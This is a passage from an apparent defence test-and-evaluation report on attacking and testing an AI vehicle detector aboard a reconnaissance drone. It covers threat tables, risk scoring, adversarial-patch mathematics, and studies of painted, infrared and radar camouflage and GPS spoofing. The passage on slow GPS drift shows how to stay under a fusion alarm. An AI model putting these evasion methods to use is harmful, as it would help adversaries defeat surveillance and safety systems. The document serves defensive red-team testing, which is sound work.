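| Enemy vehicles | Camera and infrared sensor | Vehicle detector | In | No / No / No | 4 | 3 |
| Navigation signals | Satellite antenna | Navigation receiver | In | No / No / No | 3 | 5 |
| Ground station | Radio link | Onboard computer | Both | Yes / Yes / Yes | 2 | 4 |
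| Labelling firm | Contractor's upload server | Training data store | In | Yes / Yes / No | 4 | 5 |
| Finder of a crashed drone | Onboard storage | Model file | Out | No / No / No | 4 | 3 |

**Enemy vehicles** get a technical rating of 4 and a threat rating of 3. The squadron gave the CAN bus, the wiring that connects a vehicle's electronic units, a technical rating of 4 because it can't authenticate what it receives: "If the exchange is legal and valid, it gets in." A camera is equally open because it accepts whatever light arrives. The enemy needs no access to the drone, but its pattern has to work from many heights and angles, in changing light and on two sensors. The threat rating is 3 because the enemy has the knowledge but hasn't been seen using it.

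Some testers would give a lower technical rating. The National Academies committee found that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and it thought these unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's deployed systems. But the same chapter says that an attacker can develop a pattern on a more accessible model and then use it on the real target, because such attacks often transfer between models. It also lists manipulating the environment as an attack that needs no direct access. A rating of 3 would therefore be defensible for the drone, but no lower.

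**Navigation signals: 3 and 5.** The example drone uses encrypted military signals, which are hard to forge but easier to jam. When they are jammed, the drone depends on its inertial unit, whose growing error shifts every detection on the map. Jamming doesn't exploit anything the model learned, but it belongs in the table because the fusion program combines the drone's position with the detector's boxes. The second score is 5 because the enemy jams these signals almost daily.

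The ground station is rated 2 and 4. The 2 reflects the link's protections: it is encrypted, and the drone and ground station verify each other's identity, so an intruder would probably have to steal a key or take over the ground station first. The 4 reflects the enemy's skill with radio links. Jamming should have its own row because it is much easier than breaking into the link, and a shared rating would be wrong for both.

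The labelling firm rates 4 for technical feasibility and 5 for threat. Its upload server requires an account, but any user can change any picture or label, and nobody compares the files with the originals. The squadron rated its equipment vendors 5 for technical feasibility, partly because test agencies had already demonstrated successful supply-chain attacks. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on this contractor, and crude poisoning would show up as poor accuracy in its own tests, so a 4 is fairer. The threat rating is 5 because the enemy has already broken into similar companies.

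**The finder of a crashed drone** is rated 4 and 3. The drone stores its model unencrypted, and some drones will come down in enemy territory. The technical rating is below 5 because a crash may destroy the storage. The enemy collects wrecks but is not known to have extracted a model.

The rows also affect one another. If the enemy copies the detector from a wreck and uses it to design paint for its vehicles, the technical rating for enemy vehicles should rise to 5. Neither rating covers the damage to the mission, which the group has to assess separately.

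### What these maps tend to leave out

Someone who starts from a network diagram of the drone will find the radio link, the maintenance port and the storage card, but not the trucks. The squadron's form can encourage this omission, because three of its columns cover access controls, and a row for a painted roof would have only "no" or "not applicable" in them. Those entries mean that nothing stops the attacker at that point, so they are not a reason to drop the row. The squadron entered "N/A" in all three columns for its vendors and still gave them the highest ratings in the table.

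Other maps stop at the model, but Smith and colleagues also trace its results onwards, often into storage, then through further processing and finally to a display. They treat each transfer as an interface to test. On the example drone, an intruder at the ground station could delete the box marking a truck that the detector had correctly found, and the detector would still do well on every accuracy test. The map should also include the operator. Fifty cheap decoys might not confuse the detector any more than usual, but they would give the operator fifty extra detections to judge while a real truck drove past. The National Academies committee found that researchers do not yet understand well how attacks on AI affect the people who work with it.

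The contractor's training environment is probably the easiest part to forget, because it never leaves the contractor's building. The squadron's form gives each vendor a single row, which works for a finished box of electronics. For a trained model, that row would not show the labelling firm, the downloaded weights or the training servers. The example drone's table therefore lists a component inside the contractor's network, and a full version would have several such rows.

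The Department of War's manual also leaves the training environment out of its AI row and spreads the relevant instructions over the rows for software factories, the defence industry and the supply chain. These instructions are to evaluate the development environment, if possible before anyone generates code, to monitor breaches at contractors, and to check where software and hardware came from. None of them mentions training images, labels or weights reused from other models, so the working group has to add these itself. For a learned model, it makes sense to evaluate the development environment before training starts.

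The manual assigns government testers to the software factories the government owns and leaves contractor-owned ones to the contractor. If the same division applies to the training servers, the company that built the detector will also check whether anyone tampered with it. Government testers who want to examine the servers themselves need that access written into the contract. Without it, they should keep the servers' row in the table and mark it as unexamined.

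## Ranking the risks and planning the tests

A full map of the example drone's attack surface would have dozens of entries, too many to test. The 2026 manual therefore requires a mission-based cyber risk assessment, a structured exercise that ranks possible attacks by their effect on the mission. The working group can choose its method. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) explains one that the department considers cheaper than the others. In a cyber table top, an operational team explains how it would carry out a mission, an opposing team explains how it would stop the first, and the two work out together what would happen, without attacking a real system.

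### How the exercise works

The operational team consists of users, maintainers, network defenders and engineers. The opposing team has four to eight people with experience of attacking or defending computer systems. A control team runs the exercise and reports the results.

Preparation takes one to two months. The control team collects the inputs that the Department of War's manual requires: the system's design and critical functions, threat intelligence, the attack-surface map, known vulnerabilities, earlier test results, the incident response plan, and a mission with a scenario. It also drafts the scoring scales. The Department of War warns that the longer the operational team waits to agree on its scoring scale, the more likely it is to bias the scores towards what it already believes.

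The exercise lasts three to five days. The opposing team presents one attack at a time, and the operational team explains what the crew would notice and do. Each attack takes up to 20 minutes, so a six-hour day covers about 18. Attacks on the AI component have to share this limited time with conventional ones.

Over another month or two, a smaller group gives each attack two scores from 1 to 5. The impact score measures the harm to the mission, and the likelihood score combines the attacker's cost or effort with the chance of success. The analysts use a five-by-five matrix, based on a table in NIST's guide to risk assessment, to convert each pair of scores into a risk level from very low to very high. For each attack, the final report recommends testing it, accepting the risk, mitigating the risk or analysing it further. The report also combines attacks into longer stories, called vignettes,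 because a real enemy would use several in sequence.

The scores are informed guesses. The department acknowledges that likelihood is subjective and depends heavily on the opposing team's expertise. It advises programmes to test the areas of greatest concern.

### What to add for an AI component

The guide's worked example is a surveillance drone watching a fictional camp. The sample recommendations cover malware on a maintenance laptop, phishing, false navigation signals and attackers moving between onboard computers, but none covers a trained model.

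The opposing team needs a machine-learning specialist, preferably one who has attacked the same kind of model. The guide's long list of candidates includes penetration testers, electronic warfare testers and cryptographers, but no machine-learning specialists. The catalogues it recommends that the team know cover software weaknesses and common attack patterns. The operational team should include an engineer who trained the detector and someone who has watched crews use it on long flights.

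The control team must also consider attacks that never touch a network. The guide describes an attack as a chain in which the enemy gathers information, gets access, moves between computers, sets up remote control and finally causes an effect. An enemy who paints a truck goes straight from preparation to effect. The guide's analysis spreadsheet puts access methods and effects on separate sheets, so the painted truck will appear only on the effects sheet, but analysts should still treat it as a complete attack. They can lower an attack's likelihood score when access is difficult, but that reduction doesn't apply here because the attack needs no network access.

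The scope set before an exercise can exclude such attacks. The sample exercise rules out electronic warfare such as jamming. If the example drone's control team copied that rule carelessly, it could exclude the false navigation signal from the test, and perhaps the painted truck too. It is safer to state that deception through the sensors is in scope.

The guide suggests questions for the opposing team to ask the engineers, mostly about operating systems, open ports, patches and USB sockets. For the drone, the team should also ask which public model the contractor started from, who labelled the pictures, which recordings go into retraining and what the crew sees when the detector's confidence is low. Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025), in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, offer a way to find more questions. They list the risks in each phase of a model's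 life, from data collection to deployment, such as poisoned data at the start and malicious model updates at the end. They then consider how the model interacts with people, other software and its surroundings. They report no trials of the framework, but a team could use it as a checklist in an afternoon.

Reusing the results is harder. The department is developing a library of attacks for later exercises, and each entry needs a label from version 11.3 of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional intrusions, but attacks on models are in a separate catalogue, ATLAS. A group that finds a way to attack a detector with paint therefore has no suitable label for it, and the next programme may have to work out the same attack again. Accepting ATLAS labels in the library would fix this.

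### Scoring four attacks on the example drone

Suppose the mission is to watch a road for six hours and report the position of every enemy truck, so a ground unit can avoid them. The operational team agrees on the scale below. The last column follows a sample scale in the guide. An attack gets the highest score it reaches in any column.

| Impact | Trucks missing from the report | Position error | What the enemy obtains |
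|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10% | Under 20 m | Nothing |
| 2 | 10–25% | 20–50 m | Public information |
| 3 | 25–50% | 50–200 m | Controlled information |
| 4 | 50–80% | 200 m–1 km | Controlled information or new technology |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over 1 km | Classified information |

The analysts first assume a reliable operator who watches the raw video as well as the detector's boxes, and spots and correctly labels two of every three trucks the detector misses.

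The first attack is an adversarial patch, a pattern that the enemy paints on all its truck roofs. The opposing team estimates that the pattern would hide 90 per cent of the trucks from the detector. The operator would find two-thirds of the hidden trucks, leaving 30 per cent of all the trucks out of the report, which gives an impact of 3. The likelihood is 4, the same as the technical rating for enemy vehicles in the attack-surface table.

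In the poisoned update, the enemy stages scenes for the drone to film, hoping the next retraining will teach the detector to ignore trucks with a certain marking. If this worked as well as the patch, the impact would also be 3. The likelihood is only 2, because the operator would label the staged trucks correctly and the contractor might not use those recordings.

Copying the detector from a captured aircraft has an impact of 4 because it gives the enemy new technology, even though it doesn't hide any trucks on this mission. The attack's likelihood is also 4, because the model is stored unencrypted.

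A false navigation signal could shift the reported position of every truck by more than a kilometre, so its impact is 5. Its likelihood is 2, lower than the 3 in the attack-surface table, because this score covers only forged signals, not jamming.

The analysts then repeat the scoring with an unreliable operator, who looks only at the boxes and confirms them out of habit.

| Attack | Reliable operator (likelihood, impact) | Risk | Unreliable operator (likelihood, impact) | Risk |
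|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured aircraft | 4, 4 | High | 4, 4 | High |
| Patch | 4, 3 | Moderate | 4, 5 | Very high |
| False navigation signal | 2, 5 | Moderate | 2, 5 | Moderate |
| Poisoned update | 2, 3 | Low | 3, 5 | High |

The patch moves to the top because nobody now finds the trucks that the detector misses. The poisoned update rises from last place to joint second because the operator's confirmations also serve as training labels. If the operator overlooks a truck, the recording shows a truck without a box, and training on it teaches the detector that such trucks are background. The operator's carelessness therefore makes this attack both more likely to work and more harmful. The other two scores don't change, because the operator confirms only that a box contains a truck and doesn't check where the truck is or who has a copy of the detector.

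An inattentive operator is a realistic assumption. The Mordor scenario assumes that operators fully trust their system. According to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature, so analysts have no standard figure to use. Analysts also depend on operators' accounts of their own diligence. They should record variants of the impact score under different operational assumptions, as the table top guide allows. The gap between the two scores is a good reason to test the patch with real crews.

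The matrix can also hide a connection between attacks. A copied detector would raise the patch's likelihood from 4 to 5, but NIST's table gives the same risk levels for both likelihoods, so the patch would not move up the ranking. The analysts should therefore describe the two attacks together in a vignette. Without the last column of the impact scale, the captured aircraft would have an impact of 1 and a very low risk, although it makes the most dangerous attack easier.

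For this drone, the report might recommend encrypting the stored model now, testing the patch, finding out how the contractor selects recordings for retraining, and assigning tests of the navigation signal to the spectrum testers.

### Judging the threat

None of these scores reflects whether the enemy wants to attack the detector. The manual requires intelligence about an adversary's capability, opportunity and intent as an input to the assessment, but the table top guide normally leaves intent out of the likelihood score unless intelligence specialists join the analysis. The Department of War leaves it out because intentions are hard to determine and the exercise should find whatever could do the most harm to the mission.

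This is a sensible approach to AI. An enemy that has never painted a pattern on a truck could start doing so within weeks of learning that a detector is watching the road. If analysts had ranked the attack lower because nobody had seen it, the detector would still be untested against it when the enemy started.

Public evidence that adversaries want to attack AI in weapons is mostly indirect. In the real attacks in NIST's taxonomy, fraudsters, phishing gangs and internet users attacked civilian services. These cases show that people will attack a model when they gain by it, but they don't show that an army has attacked one in a weapon. The Pentagon's live-fire rules show that its operational testers take these attacks seriously, but aren't evidence that the testers have seen any. The long history of camouflage is arguably better evidence of motive, because an army that hides its trucks from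 human observers will presumably want to hide them from a detector too.

Classified intelligence may be more direct, but the working group must request it early and precisely. An intelligence analyst may not know how the system works, so the Department of War advises describing the system's technology, architecture and mission in the request. For the example drone, the group could name the public model behind the detector, the two sensors and the labelling firm. It could then ask questions that a general briefing on enemy hackers would not cover, such as whether the enemy has recovered wrecks, tried patterns on its own vehicles or broken into labelling firms.

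Attackers can now use AI models that find software flaws, write code to exploit them and work on long tasks with little supervision. These models mainly reduce the effort needed for attacks carried out entirely on computers. Suppose the enemy poisons the drone's update by breaking into the contractor's storage and changing labels, instead of staging scenes. The opposing team might rate the likelihood of this attack as 3 for a skilled human team and 4 for the same team with AI agents. With an impact of 5, the risk would rise from high to very high.

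The other scores change less. AI can help design the patch and test it in simulation, but the enemy still has to paint it on the trucks and check the result from the air, so its score stays at 4. The false navigation signal stays at 2 unless the AI finds a weakness in the encryption or in how the receiver uses it. Recovering a wreck is physical work, although AI could help extract the model afterwards.

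Analysts should record the date and which AI tools they assumed the attacker had. The manual already lists changing threat capabilities and new attack techniques as reasons to reassess a system. An effort score from two years ago may now greatly overstate the effort an attack would take, even if the drone hasn't changed.

### Turning vague requirements into testable ones

The working group must also help to make cyber requirements measurable, and recommend changes to any that testers can't check. AI components attract requirements like this one:

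> The vehicle detector shall be robust against adversarial attack.

No test could show that a detector fails this. It doesn't name the attack, describe the attacker or define "robust". A contractor could add random speckles to some pictures, find that the detector still works and claim success. Here is a better version for the example drone:

> An attacker with a copy of the detector has four weeks to design a roof pattern. The drone and its operator shall together report at least 75 per cent of trucks carrying that pattern, in daylight and from 300 to 1,500 metres, within two minutes of each truck entering the camera's view. The system shall meet this requirement again after every retraining, against a newly designed pattern.

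The 75 per cent figure comes from the impact scale, on which losing more than a quarter of the trucks would make the impact a 3. The attacker has a copy of the detector because the table-top exercise showed that an enemy could get one from a wreck. The four-week period is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it makes results comparable across programmes. Planners still have to decide how many trucks and flights they need for a reliable result.

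A test crew that knows about the patterns may watch the video unusually closely and so meet this requirement even with a poor detector. The programme should add a limit for the detector alone, for example that it misses no more than 40 per cent of the painted trucks.

Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, propose a checklist for the detailed requirements that developers derive from the main ones. It covers whether those requirements define what the system does outside the model's safe operating limits, how monitoring will show that retraining is due, and how to swap the model. Each answer leads to a test, and a missing requirement leads to more testing. Testers test the hardware up to the limits set in the requirements, or until it fails if there are none. An AI expert examines the procedure for swapping the model; if no procedure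 exists, testers ask for a live demonstration.

The checklist is weaker on attacks. Its cybersecurity item says protections should reflect the documented threat, but its examples are access controls, firewalls, intrusion detection and incident response. A programme could satisfy that item without considering evasion attacks. Pomales and Charnetzki were also still looking for partners to pilot their method.

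### Matching attacks to the manual's test types

Once the group has a ranking and requirements, it has to choose tests. The manual tells planners to use a variety of its 26 test types. The table shows which come closest to covering each class of attack on AI.

| Attack | Closest existing test types | What they leave out | New type needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion through a sensor | System misuse and abuse; concurrent cyber and non-cyber testing | Designing an input against this particular model | Yes |
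| Poisoned training data | Supply chain; software factory | What the model learned from the data | Yes |
| Backdoor | Threat hunting; reverse engineering | Searching a model's parameters and behaviour for a trigger | Yes |
| Model extraction from a device or file | Non-IP device and component; hardening verification; penetration testing | Little | No |
| Model extraction through answers | Interface testing | How many queries the attacker needs and how good the copy is | Yes |
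| Prompt injection | Interface testing; misuse and abuse; penetration testing | Instructions hidden in ordinary text | Yes |
| Changed settings or a replaced model file | Penetration testing; software assurance | Little | No |
| False navigation signals | Cyber-electromagnetic spectrum testing | The effect on data fusion | No |

The existing types work well when the attacker has to get into a computer or extract data from hardware. For example, the manual's notes on non-IP devices mention soldering equipment and logic analysers, which testers could use to copy the detector from a wrecked drone. The existing types have gaps when the attack depends on what the model learned.

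The manual should therefore have a 27th type, *model attack testing*. Its description could be "Attack a trained model through its inputs, training data or answers, to measure how far an adversary can increase its errors, plant hidden behaviour or copy it." The considerations column would require testers to state the attacker's knowledge and effort, design the attack for the model version under test, compare the results with normal performance, use the model as installed on the system, and repeat the test after retraining. One type could cover all five gaps, because testing for them requires similar specialists and equipment.

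The main reason to add evasion to the list is that planners use the list to draw up the test strategy, which also has to set out funding, staff and schedule. If an attack is not on the list, someone has to notice the gap and argue for a test under another heading. That person will usually be a machine-learning specialist, and neither the manual nor the table top guide guarantees that one will be present. Listing evasion would also bring it into developmental testing, when repairs are still fairly cheap.

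Cloud testing also sets a precedent for giving AI its own entry on the list. The manual defines cloud testing simply as applying the other relevant tests to cloud services, but the department evidently thought that the technology's unusual responsibilities and interfaces justified a separate entry. The case for AI is stronger, because some attacks on AI need techniques that no other entry describes.

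The best argument for leaving the list unchanged is that it already has an entry for verifying the results of a risk assessment. If the tabletop exercise ranks a painted truck as a high risk, testers can test it under that entry without waiting for a new manual. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) also describes manuals as setting out what programmes must do and guidebooks as supplying the detail. The department already has guidebooks on AI, and its operational testers have to attack AI components anyway.

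Another objection is that the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging, as the Department of Defense's developmental test office says. If a manual made one attack the standard test, programmes might keep using it long after better ones appeared. A separate entry could also encourage a programme to leave the AI to specialists and overlook how an attacker could combine attacks on it with ordinary hacking. Lanus and colleagues advise testers to concentrate on what a new technology changes without forgetting established practice.

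These objections are good reasons to keep the new entry short and leave techniques to the guidebooks, but the entry is still needed. The existing entry for verifying a risk assessment helps only if somebody raised the attack during the assessment, when specialists are most likely to be missing. Until the manual changes, a group can include model attack testing in its plan under that existing entry and describe it in full. Adding the new entry would not make the test compulsory, because the manual asks for a variety of types, not all of them. To make it compulsory, the department would also have to strengthen the AI row of the attack-surface table.

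### Getting the weights and the training data

A contract can prevent a group from carrying out the right test. The Department of War's manual lists what the working group and the contracting officer should ask developers to deliver. The list includes design information, supply chain data, test reports, evidence that repairs work, and "digital twins, digital models, or cyber test assets". A separate provision covers source code or rights to reverse engineer software, "if applicable". Neither the list nor the provision includes model weights or training data. A tester might argue that a trained detector is a digital model, but a contractor will probably take the term to mean simulations because it appears beside "digital twins".

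Without the weights, testers can attack the detector only by showing it pictures and observing its answers. They may find a pattern that fools it, but if they don't, the result is much less reassuring than a failed search with the weights, because an enemy with a copy of the detector might still find one. Testers also can't examine the weights for signs of a backdoor.

Without the training data, testers can't look for altered pictures or labels, or see that nearly all the pictures were taken in sunshine. They can't confirm that their own test pictures are new to the detector, so its score may be too high. They also can't retrain the model themselves to check whether a proposed repair works. The Department of Defense warns that black-box AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, and testers without the data have a harder time choosing which scenarios to try.

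The operational test manual requires programme managers to share the training data, but they can't hand over data that the government never obtained from the contractor.

Vendors have understandable reasons to refuse. The weights are expensive to produce, and anyone with the file can run the model or build on it. A vendor may sell versions of the same model to several customers. Other companies or governments may own some of the pictures and license them on terms that forbid sharing. Outside testers sometimes work for competitors. A vendor may also worry that the data will reveal careless labelling or give the government grounds to reject the product. The department's documents cover part of the problem. The manual mentions intellectual property restrictions on reverse engineering, and the table top guide recommends nondisclosure agreements for proprietary design information.

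As a compromise, testers could use the weights and data on contractors' premises without taking copies away. The manual makes this possible by telling the working group to seek access to contractors' facilities, development environments and test laboratories, and support for government-led tests there. The contract should name the weights and data explicitly, allow testers to run their own attack software, and cover each retrained version. A weaker arrangement would have the vendor carry out the attacks while government staff watch. That would protect the vendor's property but let the vendor decide how hard to attack its own product.

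If testers get neither the files nor this kind of access, they should report how much less they knew than a capable enemy might. An enemy who recovered a wreck of the example drone, for instance, could study the weights that the contractor had withheld from the testers.

It is best to settle this before the contract exists. The manual requires programmes to set up the working group before they issue the first request for proposals. At that stage, companies are still competing, and a clause about weights and data can be one of the terms they compete on. Later, the programme would have to negotiate with the only company that has the weights and data.

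## Testing against deception through sensors

A tester who has the detector's weights can use them to search for the inputs it handles worst. This search is the core of an evasion attack. It works like training, except that the program keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the error.

### Why a small change can hide a truck

Researchers usually write the attack as an optimisation problem:

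$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel } i$$

Here $x$ is the picture, as a list of pixel brightnesses, and $y$ is the correct answer, such as a box around a truck. The function $f_\theta$ is the detector with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $L$ measures how far its output is from the correct answer. The attacker chooses $\delta$, the change to the picture, and $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change to each pixel too small for a person to notice.

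Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the simplest method in 2014. It takes a single step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and the attacker changes every pixel in that direction by the full $\varepsilon$. Later methods take many smaller steps.

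Small changes to many pixels can add up and make a detector miss its target. Suppose a simplified detector multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and reports a truck if the total is above zero. A certain truck scores 15. The attacker changes every pixel by 2 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.002, but together they lower it by 20, to −5, and the detector misses the truck.

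If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The total would typically have moved by 0.002 × √10,000, or 0.2, which is a hundredth as far. Real detectors are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often respond to small changes in a picture enough like one to have the same weakness. A detector can therefore cope well with dust, rain and random speckles and still fail against a change that an attacker computed to fool it.

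### From pixels to a painted roof

An enemy on the ground can't edit the drone's images, but it can paint its trucks in patterns meant to deceive the software that analyses them. The patterns have to work from many heights and angles, in sun and shade, and despite colour errors from printing or painting and blur from the camera. Early physical attacks, from about 2016 to 2019, showed that printed patterns could still work after such changes in favourable conditions. These attacks included stickers on road signs and a cardboard patch that hid the person holding it from detection software.

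The standard way to find a more durable pattern is *expectation over transformations*. Instead of optimising the pattern for one picture, the program optimises its average effect over many pictures and many random changes of viewing conditions:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,s\big(t(x,p)\big)\big]+a\,N(p)+b\,V(p)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the pattern and $t(x,p)$ is picture $x$ with the pattern pasted onto the truck, after a random change $t$ in distance, angle, light or blur. The score $s$ is the detector's confidence that the picture contains a truck, and $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}$ is the average over all the pictures and changes. $N$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, $V$ penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $a$ and $b$ weight the two penalties.

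These additions make a large difference. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing designed to hide people from drones. In digital tests, the pattern hid the wearer in 93 per cent of cases, but in only 59 per cent when training did not vary the person's size in the picture. The smoothness penalty also matters. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes patterned strips designed to be laid around a parked car. Without the penalty, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 33 per cent on average. They lowered it by 81 per cent with $b$ set to 1, and by 47 per cent with $b$ set to 40, which made the pattern almost uniform.

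Distance limits the effect of any pattern because the camera captures less detail from farther away. Suppose one pixel of the example drone's camera covers 2 centimetres of ground from 300 metres up and 10 centimetres from 1,500 metres. A truck roof 2.5 metres wide would then span 125 pixels from 300 metres and 25 from 1,500 metres. The camera could distinguish 5-centimetre squares in a pattern from 300 metres, but from 1,500 metres the squares would merge into their average colour.

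### Attacks on the model and attacks on the measurement

A camera records a painted roof accurately, but the model misreads the image. Other attacks corrupt the data before it reaches the model, so a person looking at the screen could also be wrong.

| Sensor | Attack on the model | Attack on the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Video camera | Computed pattern on a vehicle | Laser glare, or sound that shakes the image stabiliser |
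| Infrared camera | Cold or reflective patches in a computed layout | Heat source that upsets contrast or calibration |
| Imaging radar | Metal reflectors at computed positions | Transmitted false echoes |
| Lidar | Object with a computed shape | Laser pulses that create false points |
| Satellite navigation | None, unless the receiver contains a trained model | Jamming or false signals |

In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues attacked three commercial infrared cameras with heat sources such as ordinary heat lamps. These cameras constantly adjust their contrast, and a strong heat source in view can disrupt the adjustment and make a pedestrian fade into the background. The cameras also recalibrate every few minutes, and a warm shape in view during recalibration can leave a ghost image that appears minutes after the shape is gone. In driving tests at up to 40 kilometres an hour,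 the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100 per cent of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91 per cent.

On a standard set of driving images, the contrast attack cut pedestrian detection accuracy by about 50 per cent. Better signal processing reduced that loss to 4 per cent without any change to the detector. Feeding the model only stored infrared images will not reveal this weakness, because the camera has already processed them, so testers have to point the real camera at a real heat source.

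Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes both kinds of attack on it. In a 2021 study, 3D-printed objects deceived a car's camera and lidar at the same time. In a 2022 study, false laser returns defeated all eight perception programs tested, including some that also used a camera. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists metal-foil objects that have a similar effect on car radar. The example drone has no lidar, but many unmanned ground vehicles use it to steer.

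Satellite navigation usually involves no learned model, so the attack is entirely on the measurement. A receiver works out its distance $d$ from each satellite by timing the signal:

$$d=c\,\Delta t$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the travel time and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. A false signal that arrives one microsecond late adds 300 metres to one of the distances. If all the signals are equally late, the main effect is an error in the receiver's clock, but unequal delays move the calculated position.

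The example drone's fusion program can use the inertial unit as a check, raising an alarm when the two positions differ by too much. Suppose the inertial unit's error can grow by 10 metres a minute. A sudden jump of 500 metres early in the flight would set off the alarm. A false position that drifts by 5 metres a minute would not, even though it would be 500 metres out after 100 minutes. Testers should try both sudden jumps and slow drifts.

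### Experiments from the air, in infrared and by radar

Woo and Lee ran the experiment closest to the example drone's task. They trained YOLOv3, a fast public detector from 2018, further on overhead pictures of cars and then attacked it. They computed one pattern for a roof sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and others for strips on the ground around the car. They pasted the patterns into aerial pictures and measured mean average precision, a combined score for missed and false detections.

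The detector scored 56 per cent on clean pictures, 20 per cent with a random pattern on the roof, and 6 per cent with a computed pattern of the same size. So covering the roof with a random pattern was enough to lose 36 of the 50 points, and computing the pattern added only 14. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the loss mainly to the computed patterns. Their confidence figures support them better, since the detector's confidence fell by 73 per cent with the computed roof pattern and by 29 per cent with the random one.

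In the physical trials, cameras about 40 metres up a building and 60 metres up on a drone filmed three cars. In the street, the roof pattern reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. In the car park, the results ranged from 21 to 75 per cent. The strips had reduced confidence the most in edited pictures, but outdoors they worked less well than the roof pattern, probably because they have to lie in exactly the right place around the car. The table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by another team, so these measurements may be older than the rest.

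Infrared patterns need different materials. An infrared camera records how much heat a surface radiates, which depends on its temperature and its emissivity, or how readily it gives off heat. Aluminium foil has low emissivity and looks cold even on a warm body. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, arranged foil and insulating tape in a computed grid on people's upper bodies. In edited pictures, the pattern hid 81 per cent of people from the detector, while random patches hid 5 per cent. The reported advantage over a plain black square of the same size was only 41 per cent.

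Outdoors, success depended heavily on the background. A general-purpose pattern succeeded in 82 per cent of cases among vegetation but 53 per cent in town. A pattern tuned for vegetation succeeded in 91 per cent of cases there but 31 per cent in town. The team therefore built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so that the wearer could switch patterns.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, put cold packs on people to hide them from a detector, without using the detector's weights. Their program tried many layouts and kept those that most reduced the detector's confidence. The final layout hid people in every picture taken at distances of up to 6 metres and in 85 per cent of those taken at 8.4 metres, with 23 to 37 pictures at each distance. These distances are useful for a security camera but far shorter than those at which a reconnaissance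 aircraft operates.

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from microwave echoes collected along a flight path. People find these images hard to read, so armies have a strong reason to let software interpret them. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated an enemy who places corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send radar energy straight back, on and around military vehicles. The study used MSTAR, a long-established set of radar images of military vehicles, and assumed that the enemy didn't know which direction the radar would look from.

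Four reflectors at computed positions made the recognition model misidentify vehicles in 69 per cent of cases. Four reflectors at random positions, still facing all four quarters, did so in 7 per cent. Eight computed reflectors raised the rate to 82 per cent, and when the attacker knew the radar's exact viewing angle, a single reflector caused misidentification in 99 per cent of cases. These results come from a simulation that left out radar shadows and the echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector. Lemeire and colleagues point out that nobody had validated such an attack in a real flight. The reflectors also need precise placement, and some of the computed positions might block a hatch or a sight.

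| Study | Test | Random control | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | Aerial pictures of cars, edited | Precision falls from 56% to 20% | Precision falls from 56% to 6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Infrared pictures of people, edited | Hides 5% | Hides 81% |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Simulated radar pictures of military vehicles | Misidentifies 7% | Misidentifies 69% |

### When a second sensor helps

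Suppose an enemy covers its trucks with patterned, foil-backed sheets to fool both the camera and the infrared sensor on the example drone. The sheet hides a truck from the camera on 80 per cent of passes and from the infrared sensor on 60 per cent. If the fusion program accepts a vehicle that either sensor finds, and the two sensors fail independently, the drone misses the truck on 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of passes. But a steep angle or long distance may help the sheet fool both sensors at once, which could raise the share of misses to as much as 60 per cent. Testers therefore have to attack both sensors together and count how often both fail, because multiplying the results of separate tests could understate the misses.

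Many newer systems combine the sensors' data inside the model, before there are any boxes to compare. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar systems on recorded driving data. They simulated eight attacks on the camera, such as blur and an extra lens, and three on the radar, attacking one sensor at a time. The camera attacks badly damaged both object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data was still good. The radar attacks did much less harm.

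Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems depend heavily on the camera's dense image and filter the sparse radar points. The radar's apparent robustness is therefore not very reassuring, because a system that relies little on its radar will survive attacks on the radar but can't fall back on it when the camera fails.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found a similar problem with infrared. Their contrast attack cut the accuracy of models that combined infrared with an ordinary camera by 45 per cent, only slightly less than the 50 per cent for infrared alone. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on infrared sensing, warns that the problem can be worse at night, when vehicles often give more weight to infrared and a false infrared object can determine the result by itself.

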